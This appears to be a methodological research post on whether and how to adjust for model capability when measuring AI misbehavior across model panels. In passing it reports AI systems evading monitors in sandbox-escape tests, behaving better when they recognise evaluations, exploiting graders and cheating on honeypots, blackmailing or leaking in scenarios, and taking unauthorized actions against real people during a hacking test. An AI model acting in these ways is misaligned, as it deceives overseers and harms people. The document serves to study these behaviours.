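Now suppose that capability has no effect on misbehavior. The recipe raises capability by 1 unit and misbehavior by 2 points. An unmeasured factor raises capability by 1 unit and misbehavior by 5 points. This factor might be a long period of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on tasks that are easy to cheat on. Nothing else affects capability, and developers use the recipe equally often with and without the factor.

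| Model | Recipe | Unmeasured factor | Capability | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Old | Absent | 0 | 10% |
| Q | Old | Present | 1 | 15% |
| R | New | Absent | 1 | 12% |
| S | New | Present | 2 | 17% |

The simple averages are 14.5 percent for the new recipe and 12.5 percent for the old, and the 2-point difference is the true effect. A researcher who adjusts for capability compares Q with R and finds the new recipe 3 points better. This estimate has the wrong sign because Q reached R's capability through the factor that causes most of the misbehavior.

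Let T be the recipe (0 or 1), U the factor and C capability. Then C = T + U, and the misbehavior rate is 10 + 2T + 5U. The researcher can see C but not U. Substituting U = C − T gives a rate of 10 + 2T + 5(C − T), or 10 − 3T + 5C. The regression therefore gives a coefficient of −3 for the recipe and 5 for capability, although capability has no effect on misbehavior here.

The bias is this large because the recipe and the factor are the only causes of capability. If unrelated influences added as much variation to capability as the factor does, holding capability fixed would give less information about the factor. The adjusted estimate would then be −0.5 instead of −3, but it would still have the wrong sign.

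Real panels probably combine both cases. Smit and colleagues point out that a mediator becomes a collider whenever something unmeasured affects both it and the outcome. Adjusting for it then removes the part of the effect that passes through it and also introduces a false association, and the two errors may add up or partly cancel.

Excluding some runs is also a form of adjustment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, without alerting a monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the results, and the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gave the details in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than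 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64 percent of its total. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there. The 45 percent is a better measure of skill at evasion, and the 16 percent is closer to a misbehavior rate. Comparing models only on the runs they attempt also risks collider bias, because a model that refuses the harder escapes is scored on an easier set.

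### Release date and reinforcement learning

Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more recent safety training, so a comparison that ignores release date can hide a harmful effect of capability. Suppose that the typical capability score rises by 10 points a year and that each point adds 0.2 points of misbehavior, for a total of 2. Over the same year, better safety training lowers misbehavior by 6 points. Misbehavior then falls by 4 points a year, and a researcher who plots it against capability finds that it falls by 0.4 points per capability point, even though greater capability raises it.

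Controlling for release date would fix this if models released at the same time differed enough in capability. If capability were perfectly correlated with release date, no regression could separate their effects. Controlling for safety training would also work, because it lies on the path from release date to misbehavior, but developers seldom publish enough about it to construct a usable variable.

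Reinforcement learning may be another common cause. It can make a model better at completing tasks and also more inclined to seek reward by whatever means work, and training experiments can test both effects directly. Reinforcement learning is therefore a confounder to control for when asking whether capability causes reward-seeking. But a study of whether reinforcement learning makes models misbehave should not control for capability, because reinforcement learning changes it. *The curse of dimensionality*, a paper on childhood diarrhea in western Kenya, describes the same situation with two risk factors, one of which causes the other. It recommends a separate regression for each, leaving out the later factor when estimating the effect of the earlier one.

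Many researchers instead read both answers off one table. In a review that Smit and colleagues cite, about seven in ten observational studies of multiple risk factors adjusted every factor for all the others. The same mistake is easy to make with a regression of misbehavior on capability, developer and release date, because the developer coefficient excludes any effect the developer has on misbehavior by making its models more capable.

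### Models that recognize tests

A more capable model may be better at noticing that it is being tested and may behave well for that reason. In that case, capability lowers the model's measured misbehavior rate without changing its disposition to misbehave. Test recognition is then a mediator between capability and behavior in tests, but it does not affect behavior in real use.

Suppose two models behave perfectly whenever they recognize a test, and the weaker one recognizes 10 percent of tests while the stronger one recognizes 60 percent. If both would cheat on 20 percent of real tasks, testers will measure rates of 18 and 8 percent, and capability will appear to make models more honest. If the stronger model would instead cheat on 45 percent of real tasks, testers will measure 18 percent for both. There would then be no trend to adjust for, even though the stronger model cheats on real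 tasks more than twice as often as the weaker one.

Some evidence suggests that recognition of evaluations grows with capability. OpenAI has written that more capable models appear more aware of their situation, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which recognition increased with model size in open-weight families. In 96 percent of runs of one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网, though it may not have acted on that possibility.

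In Anthropic's own audits, an investigator examines the model's internal activity for signs that it is treating the situation as a test and that this shapes a choice it makes (cheema 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The investigator found such signs in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

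Interventions are more informative because they change the model's recognition of tests without changing the rest of the model. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

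In a smaller experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) added one sentence to the start of a prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The task was a honeypot, a scenario built to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53. The gap between the models was therefore 23 points without the sentence and 46 with it. The sentence changes neither model's capability score, so a fixed correction for capability would shift both gaps equally, and they would still differ by 23 points. peralice calls the results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative. However, peralice also found that Fable 5.2 exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary task, and judged the model about as prone to such behavior as Claude Opus 5.5.

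Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was looking for improved their results, and naming the wrong objective made them worse. The models that most often guessed the objective wrong had the largest gaps between tests and real use. For example, a model that believes it is in a test of hacking skill may ignore a restriction that it would respect in real use.

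A capability score is a poor substitute for measuring whether a model recognizes evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring this recognition across 37 open models, and only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant.

The effects of release date and test recognition can be hard to separate even when testers have full transcripts. In July 2026, AISI found that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. When AISI (2026) investigated, newer Claude models attacked less and more often wrote that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports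 that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Adjusting for capability would not settle the disagreement, since both explanations predict better results from newer and more capable models.

### Does a benchmark measure anything besides capability?

Adjustment is easiest to defend when general capability is a confounder, meaning that it can raise a model's scores on two safety tests even though neither score causes the other. Without adjustment, a test could appear valid just because it is difficult.

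The objection to adjustment is that capability may shape the disposition as well as the score. Suppose honesty rose in exact proportion to capability, and two tests measured honesty perfectly. After adjustment, their scores would have no variation left to correlate, and a researcher might dismiss both as capability tests. A similar problem arises if knowledge is part of the safety property, as it is for giving true answers. A low adjusted correlation therefore shows only that the researcher can't use this panel to separate what the test measures from capability, not that the test is invalid. Adjustment still seems right for this question, provided the researcher also reports the unadjusted correlation.

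### Does one developer's model behave worse than another's?

In an unadjusted comparison, a developer can get credit for safety because its model is weak. For example, the smartphone agent AutoGLM had a slightly lower rate of unsafe actions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that doesn't show that its developer did better safety work. Someone judging the quality of safety training wants to know how the two models would compare at equal capability, which is a direct effect.

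Adjusting for capability may also partly control for an unmeasured confounder, such as a company's wealth. Wealthy companies can afford better training recipes, more capable models and more safety staff. Smit and colleagues discuss this kind of partial adjustment and urge extreme caution, because it helps only if the confounding it removes is larger than the bias it introduces.

However, the developer chose the recipe that produced both the capability and the misbehavior, and its customers get both. Adjustment can also erase a difference that has nothing to do with capability. Suppose developer X has models with capability scores of 60 and 70 that both misbehave in 12 percent of runs, and developer Y has models scoring 30 and 40 that both misbehave in 4 percent. Capability makes no difference within either company. A straight line fitted to the four models still rises by 0.24 percentage points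 per point of capability, and after subtracting this trend, X's models average only 0.8 percentage points worse than Y's. Adding the developer to the regression reduces the slope to zero and restores the gap of 8 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues found something like this on their panel of 41 models from 12 developers. Within developers, the correlation between capability and safety varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for scenarios that tempt models to misbehave and +0.26 for jailbreaks. After the team removed capability from the safety rankings, the developer still accounted for roughly 34 percent of the remaining variation in the tempting scenarios and 57 percent in jailbreaks. The difference between developers remained when the team left out any one developer, with shares of 27 to 39 percent and 41 to 69 percent, respectively. Its exact size depends on the slope used to adjust for capability,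 which may reflect differences between developers.

### Does misbehavior rise as models improve?

Adjusting can still be reasonable here, because the direct effect helps show whether developers could reduce misbehavior without losing capability. If newer recipes add misbehavior directly, developers could change the recipes and keep the capability. If all the added misbehavior comes through capability, changing the recipe won't help unless the model also becomes weaker or the developer adds some other safeguard.

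Adjusting for general capability is a poor way to study how misbehavior changes as models become more capable, because the adjustment removes that trend. Researchers studying the trend should treat capability as the cause and control for factors that affect both capability and misbehavior, such as release date and developer.

Controlling for release date helps to isolate the effect of capability when safety training stays the same, but predicting how next year's models will behave requires the combined trend, without that adjustment. In the example above, that trend is a fall of 4 points a year, which is a sensible forecast only while safety training keeps improving at the same pace.

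### Choosing the estimate

Whether to adjust for capability depends on which change the researcher is studying and whether that change also affects capability. If the change doesn't affect capability, but capability affects the outcome, the researcher should adjust for capability. If the change does affect capability, the researcher should report the unadjusted difference as the total effect. The researcher can also report an adjusted difference, but only as a direct effect and only with controls for whatever else raises both capability and misbehavior. If capability is itself the change being studied, the researcher should never adjust for it.

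| Question | Role of capability | Estimate to report |
|---|---|---|
| Do two safety tests agree for reasons other than skill? | Confounder | Correlation after removing capability |
| Whose model will misbehave more often in use? | Mediator | Unadjusted difference in rates, from realistic tests |
| Whose training leads to worse conduct at equal capability? | Mediator and possibly collider | Adjusted difference, with controls for other causes of both |
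| Does capability itself raise misbehavior? | The cause under study | Slope on capability, controlling for release date and developer |
| How will the next generation behave? | Part of the trend | Unadjusted trend over time |

Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment*, warned that no single approach suits every observational study, because estimates can be biased whether or not they adjust for a consequence of the treatment. When researchers can't agree on the causal diagram, they should publish both estimates and say which arrows each one assumes. In the collider example those estimates are +2 and −3, and a reader who saw only the adjusted one would choose the worse recipe.

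## Regression studies: comparing models after removing capability

When an adjusted comparison is the right one, researchers usually regress misbehavior on capability and compare the models' residuals. The results are often much less certain than they look, because the studies include few models and many of those come from the same few developers.

### Ranking models by their residuals

Suppose four models score 130, 140, 150 and 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and misbehave in 10, 14, 12 and 20 percent of runs, respectively. These scores are realistic. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

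The average capability score is 145 and the average rate is 14 percent. To get the slope of the regression line, a researcher multiplies each model's distance from the average capability by its distance from the average rate, adds up the four products, and divides by the sum of the squared capability distances:

slope = (60 + 0 − 10 + 90) ÷ (225 + 25 + 25 + 225) = 140 ÷ 500 = 0.28.

Each additional point of capability is associated with 0.28 percentage points more misbehavior. The regression line passes through the point for average capability and average misbehavior, so the expected misbehavior rate, in percent, is 0.28 × capability − 26.6.

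| Model | Capability | Misbehavior rate | Expected rate | Residual | Place before adjustment | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 130 | 10% | 9.8% | +0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| K | 140 | 14% | 12.6% | +1.4 | 3 | 3 |
| L | 150 | 12% | 15.4% | −3.4 | 2 | 1 |
| M | 160 | 20% | 18.2% | +1.8 | 4 | 4 |

J has the lowest misbehavior rate, but L is the best-behaved model after adjustment. L misbehaves 2 points more often than J, but the regression line predicts a gap of 5.6 points.

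L has a capability score 20 points higher than J's and a misbehavior rate 2 percentage points higher, so it ranks ahead of J after adjustment only if the true slope is more than 0.1. The 95 percent interval for the slope runs from −0.28 to +0.84, so these four models can't show whether the slope is that steep. The line is also fitted to the same models it is used to compare. If the researcher leaves out M, the slope falls to exactly 0.1, and J and L tie for first place.

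Some researchers then use the residuals as data in a second analysis, for example to compare developers. *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology* (Freckleton, 2002) criticizes this two-step method because it gives biased estimates whenever the explanatory variables are correlated. A single regression containing all of them avoids this bias. The bias explains why subtracting the capability trend shrank the gap between developers X and Y so much in the earlier example. The correlation between developer and capability in that panel was about 0.95, so the two-step method keeps only 1 − 0.95², or about a tenth, of the real difference.

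### Partial rank correlation

A partial Spearman correlation measures how closely two safety tests agree in ranking models after adjusting for capability. Suppose the same four models are also tested for resistance to jailbreaks and give harmful answers to 6, 15, 33 and 24 percent of the prompts.

The researcher ranks the models from lowest to highest on capability and on each test, then regresses each test's ranks on the capability ranks. In this example, both regressions give the same line, expected rank = 0.5 + 0.8 × capability rank. The researcher then subtracts the expected ranks from the actual ranks to get a set of residuals for each test.

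| Model | Capability rank | Misbehavior rank | Jailbreak rank | Expected rank | Misbehavior residual | Jailbreak residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| K | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| L | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.9 | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| M | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns of residuals. The rank correlation between the two tests was +0.4 before adjustment and −0.67 after it. The tests agreed only because both rates rise with capability. Models that look worse than expected for their capability on one test tend to look better than expected on the other.

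There is also a shortcut formula. If r₁₂ is the rank correlation between the tests, and r₁c and r₂c are their rank correlations with capability, then

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) ÷ √((1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²)).

Here that is (0.4 − 0.64) ÷ 0.36 = −0.67.

Researchers differ on whether to rank the residuals again before correlating them. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, correlates them as they are. Wang and colleagues rank them again first, which would give −0.4 for the four models. The choice matters less with more models. When Wang and colleagues tried both versions on 18 models, their strongest adjusted correlation barely changed (+0.75 and +0.74), but two weaker ones swapped order, from +0.41 and +0.47 to +0.49 and +0.41.

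Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Covariate-adjusted Spearman's rank correlation with probability-scale residuals* that the traditional partial Spearman correlation doesn't estimate any sensible quantity in the wider population. Ranks depend on which other models are in the panel, so it is unclear what the correlation would converge to as the panel grew. Their alternative replaces the rank residual with one based on probabilities. A model that misbehaves more than 90 percent of models with its capability would has a residual of 2 × 0.9 − 1 = +0.8, and a model at the median has a residual of 0. Estimating those probabilities requires a statistical model of how misbehavior varies at each level of capability, which is hard to check with twenty AI models.

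### Four agent-safety benchmarks, adjusted

Wang and colleagues used partial rank correlations to test whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. An earlier paper, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), had given reason for doubt. It ranked twelve models on four such benchmarks and found a Kendall's W of 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement among the rankings) to 1 (complete agreement). Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

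Wang and colleagues ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 and 2025:

- R-Judge shows a model 571 records of past agent activity and asks whether each one is unsafe.
- InjecAgent hides malicious instructions in the results that tools return, and checks whether the model follows them (300 items).
- AgentHarm asks the model to carry out 44 harmful multi-step tasks.
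- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, in a simulated workplace. The team had results for only five models and drew no conclusions from them.

The capability score is the average of a model's standardized results on 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions. The team ran both exams under the same conditions for every model instead of using developers' published scores. The exams test knowledge and reasoning, so "adjusted for capability" here does not include adjusting for skill at using tools.

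They then compared the benchmarks with three outside measures. The first is success on 40 simulated customer-service tasks. The second is how often a model avoids blackmail or leaking in 100 decisions from fictional scenarios. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85 percent of these decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1 percent. The third is safety on 50 forbidden requests, averaged over three jailbreak methods because half the models refused every request under the first method tested. In the table, every measure is scored so that higher means safer or more successful. The first row shows plain correlations with capability, and the other rows show correlations after removing capability.

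| | Customer-service success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge (harmless records judged correctly) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks is −0.44, but the interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09, so it includes zero. There is stronger evidence that this correlation differs from capability's correlation with customer service. Among the 20 models with both results, the two correlations differ by about 1.0, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48, and the difference stayed close to that value when the team left out any single developer.

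Of the nine adjusted correlations, only AgentHarm's +0.72 with jailbreak safety was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues attribute this correlation to both tests measuring the same thing, whether a model complies with harmful requests. The correlation is not evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general, and AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only +0.13. Adjusting for capability probably changed the +0.72 very little, because capability had almost no correlation with the jailbreak results.

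Since AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, incompetence could have produced some of the agreement. The team checked this by replacing the AgentHarm score with the rate at which models refused its tasks, as judged by a Gemini model, and the correlation was still +0.67. Missing results are a bigger concern, because two models, Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B, had no usable AgentHarm score. The team tried every possible pair of scores for them, and the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. But if both models had scored 0.90, the interval around the correlation would have included zero.

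The other adjusted correlations depend heavily on how the benchmarks are scored. The +0.37 for R-Judge uses the share of harmless records that a model calls harmless. The correlation falls to +0.04 if the score is instead the average of that share and the share of unsafe records the model catches. R-Judge's official score, F1, is a poor alternative, because a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models tested, all of which can tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree.

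InjecAgent has a different problem because weak models often produce output that can't be scored. Only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 responses were valid, and it resisted the hidden instructions in 32 percent of those. Counting its invalid responses as safe would raise the figure to 74 percent, and counting them as successful attacks would lower it to 12 percent. Valid output correlated with capability at +0.55 across the panel, so capability affects which responses count toward the score, and regressing on capability afterward doesn't undo that selection.

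### How results changed as the panel grew

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm across their first seven models, but +0.02 across 18. The first seven seemed to show a trade-off, because models that were good at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge tended to do badly on AgentHarm. To see how surprising the early result was, the team drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The result for 18 models is also uncertain, because leaving out one developer's models at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39.

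Other early correlations also weakened as more models were included. MMLU's correlation with the same R-Judge measure fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20. The adjusted correlation between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail and leaks fell from +0.41 on the 18 models that had taken every test to +0.23 on 25 models, below the team's threshold of 0.30 for continuing. Even small changes in the set of models affected the results. InjecAgent's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was +0.28 on 21 models and +0.47 on the 18.

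The most important result to weaken was the correlation between capability and safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, which went from −0.44 to −0.16 when the team added 19 newer models in July 2026. The correlation was +0.54 among the six models added first and +0.01 among the 13 added later.

The data don't establish that the original finding was wrong or that the link between capability and misconduct no longer holds for newer models. The new correlation of −0.16 has an interval from −0.54 to +0.22, which includes both zero and the original −0.44. The increase of 0.27 has an interval from −0.25 to +0.78. The new figure isn't an independent check on the old one, because the 40 models include the original 21. The mix of developers doesn't explain the shift, since samples of the larger panel with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17.

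Before the second round, the team predicted a correlation between −0.20 and +0.25 with an interval that excluded −0.44. The correlation fell within the predicted range, but the interval included −0.44. The team describes all its analyses as exploratory because it planned each stage after seeing the results of the one before.

### Statistical power

Most of the adjusted correlations in the table above are not statistically significant. How strongly this suggests that the benchmarks are unrelated to the outcomes depends on the study's power, which is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power.

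Wang and colleagues estimated by simulation that with 18 models they had about a 35 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 between the benchmarks and the outcomes. The smallest correlation they could detect 80 percent of the time was 0.62. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 that reliably would take roughly 50 independent models.

Suppose a researcher initially thinks the true correlation is equally likely to be 0.4 or zero, and a study with 35 percent power then finds no significant correlation. This happens 65 percent of the time if the true correlation is 0.4 and 95 percent of the time if it is zero, so the researcher should lower the probability of a real correlation from 50 percent to 0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.95), or 41 percent. With 80 percent power, the same result would lower it to 17 percent.

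Low power also makes positive findings less trustworthy, as *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, a paper on neuroscience research, explains. The share of significant findings that are real is

power × R ÷ (power × R + α),

where R is the odds, before the study, that an association is real, and α is the significance threshold, usually 0.05. If one in five of the associations that researchers test is real, R is 0.25. The share is then 80 percent for studies with 80 percent power and 64 percent for studies with 35 percent power. Small studies exaggerate as well. With 18 models, an adjusted correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so a study that detects a true correlation of 0.4 will always overstate it.

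To show that an association is absent, a researcher can run an equivalence test, which involves choosing a range of correlations too small to matter and testing whether the data rule out everything outside it. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models leave out important clinical information, ranked five models by the intensity of their safety training and compared this order with one of its measures. The correlation was 0.10, far below the roughly 0.9 needed for significance with five models. An equivalence test for a correlation within 0.30 of zero also failed, because the interval ran from −0.79 to +0.85. The data therefore could not show either that the relationship existed or that it was negligible.

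*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* concludes that capability doesn't predict misconduct, but the same caution applies, since the interval around the paper's correlation of −0.07 runs from about −0.6 to +0.5.

### Why models from one developer are not independent

All these calculations treat each model as independent evidence. But models from one developer often share training data, methods and staff, and some are built on others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of 349 models and found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or used the same architecture. Two related Llama models gave the same answer in 97 percent of the cases where both were wrong. More accurate models also agreed more with one another, so a panel of frontier models may provide less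 independent evidence than the number of models in it would imply.

Running each model more often does not help with this. Treating repeated responses from one model as if they came from different subjects is called pseudoreplication. When a study has very few independent models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends describing the models tested and not generalizing to models at large.

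One remedy is to resample by developer. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. An ordinary bootstrap draws individual models, while this version draws whole developers and includes all of each one's models, twice if that developer is drawn twice. If the result depends on one company's models, it will change a great deal between samples that include the company and samples that don't.

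The +0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety is based on 19 models from eight developers. Wang and colleagues calculated its interval by resampling the developers with replacement. There are only 6,435 possible combinations, so they used all of them instead of a random selection. The interval runs from +0.17 to +0.97, compared with about +0.39 to +0.89 if the 19 models had been independent. Eight developers are few for this method, and the team presents its intervals as descriptions of this panel rather than formal tests.

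Another remedy is to add developer effects to the regression, giving each developer its own baseline:

misbehavior rate = baseline of the model's developer + slope × capability score.

The slope then reflects only comparisons between models of the same developer. Rank correlations can be restricted in the same way. Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, show that a rank correlation within groups is identical to a partial rank correlation that adjusts for group membership. They also show that the ordinary rank correlation is approximately a weighted mixture of the correlations between and within groups. If half the variation in both capability and misbehavior lies between developers, the two correlations get equal weight. A correlation of +0.6 between developers and −0.2 within them would then give about +0.2 overall, hiding the negative correlation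 within developers.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, attacks succeeded less often where the model scored higher on a version of MMLU in that language (correlation −0.47). After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. A model was therefore no safer in the languages where its score was unusually high. However, subtracting each model's average also removes any effect of overall capability differences between models, so the −0.03 can't show whether more capable models are safer.

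Developer baselines have a similar drawback. A developer with only one model provides no information about the slope, and three of the nine developers in Wang and colleagues' original panel had only one. Each remaining slope is estimated from only a few models, and the slopes even differed in sign across developers.

A compromise is to treat the baselines as random effects, which assumes they come from the same bell curve. Baselines for developers with few models are then pulled toward the average, so those developers can stay in the analysis. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical skill across languages, includes a random effect for each model family so that versions from the same family aren't treated as independent observations. But estimating the spread of a bell curve takes more than a handful of families. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) covered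 only three. One of its regressions included six kinds of variation between families, and there was only enough data to estimate two.

Differences between developers can also explain apparent capability trends. Järviniemi and colleagues gave every pairing of model and scenario its own baseline and measured how much each model's behavior changed when they altered the scenario, for example by adding a conflict between the model's goals and those of the people it worked for. Across four capability groups, a goal conflict increased misbehavior more in the more capable groups. But the effect was especially large in the three Claude 4.5 models, two of which were in the top group. In transcripts from the scenario with the largest effects, the team found that models had often asked the user for clarification instead of sending an email as instructed, which was scored as misbehavior. The effect of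 adding irrelevant material to a scenario clearly varied by developer. It made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and made almost no difference to Google's.

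## Errors in capability scores and what they leave behind

A regression adjusts for capability using a score, which is an estimate with errors. Any capability differences the score misses remain in the results and look like differences in disposition. Epidemiologists call this residual confounding, which occurs when the control variable measures the confounder badly or incompletely.

### What researchers use as the control

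Studies of AI misbehavior have controlled for anything from a single exam to an index of several dozen benchmarks.

| Control | Study that used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One knowledge exam (MMLU) | Zhao and colleagues, on coding agents | Covers knowledge only |
| Average of two exams (MMLU and GPQA) | Wang and colleagues, on agent safety | Leaves out skill at using tools |
| Votes on chatbot answers (LMArena) | Sehwag and colleagues, on forbidden tools | Reflects what voters like |
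| Epoch Capabilities Index | Petrova and Burden, on alignment | Reduces many skills to one number |

Preference votes are probably the least suitable. Voters may prefer a model that refuses less, in which case adjusting for their votes also partly adjusts for the safety training whose effect the researcher wants to measure. Developers can also influence the ratings. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites earlier work showing that selective reporting of commercial models' results distorted the rankings on this leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena.

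### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks distinguish between models for only a few months or years. Before that, all models score near zero, and afterward they all score near the maximum. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks so that researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same ones.

The method resembles an item response model, which psychologists use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of test questions from the same set of answers. In Epoch's version, whole benchmarks take the place of questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that

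expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, models with capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 should score 27, 50 and 73 percent. If the slope were 0.2, they should score 12, 50 and 88 percent, so the benchmark would separate these three models better but would be useless over a wider range.

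Each model's C and each benchmark's D and α have to be estimated from scores. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values that together best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This works because some models were tested on more than one benchmark. If a model was tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores indicate how much harder the new one is, so models tested only on the old one can be compared with models tested only on the new one.

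The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Two values must therefore be fixed, as the freezing and boiling points of water are in Celsius. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues instead fixed the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Ratios are meaningless on either scale because the zero point is arbitrary, so a model with an index of 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one with 130.

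The index is a better control than most single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested it against time horizons, which the organization METR estimates from how long people need for the tasks a model can complete. The index accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75 percent for GPQA and a median of 62 percent across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. A few benchmarks beat the index, but each had results for at most 13 of the models.

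Epoch recalculates every value when new results arrive, so a model's index can change even if its own results haven't. Researchers who adjust for the index should therefore record the date of the version they used. Epoch also requires at least four benchmark results per model and warns that a highly specialized model may get a low index despite being very good in its field.

### The second component

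A single number can describe capability well only if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But at a correlation of 0.73, the ranking on one benchmark accounts for only about half the variance in the ranking on another. Epoch points out that the median correlation, like Ren and colleagues' correlations, depends on the range of models in the panel.

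Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after accounting for general capability. It applies principal component analysis, the technique behind Ren and colleagues' capability score, to the data behind the index. The first component captures about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it appears to measure general capability. The second gives positive weights to tests of agents that operate computers or do simulated office work, and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced math problems. The five models that score highest on the second component are all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 is at the opposite end.

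The evidence for this component is modest, because the component is only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce. But Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in individual results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability estimate predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

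This affects comparisons of developers because most tests of sabotage, blackmail and cheating have the model act as an agent. If agentic skill helps a model misbehave, an adjustment based on the index will be too small for Claude models, and they will look worse than they would in a comparison at equal agentic skill. If the safe response requires agentic skill, as in Zhao and colleagues' coding tasks, Claude models will look better than they would in that comparison.

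The Epoch post offers two explanations for why one component dominates. A single underlying ability may drive performance everywhere, or the abilities may be unrelated, and developers with enough money improve them all at once because customers want them all. The post takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second. If that is right, a capability score partly measures how much a developer has invested, so adjusting for capability may also partly adjust for the developer's wealth.

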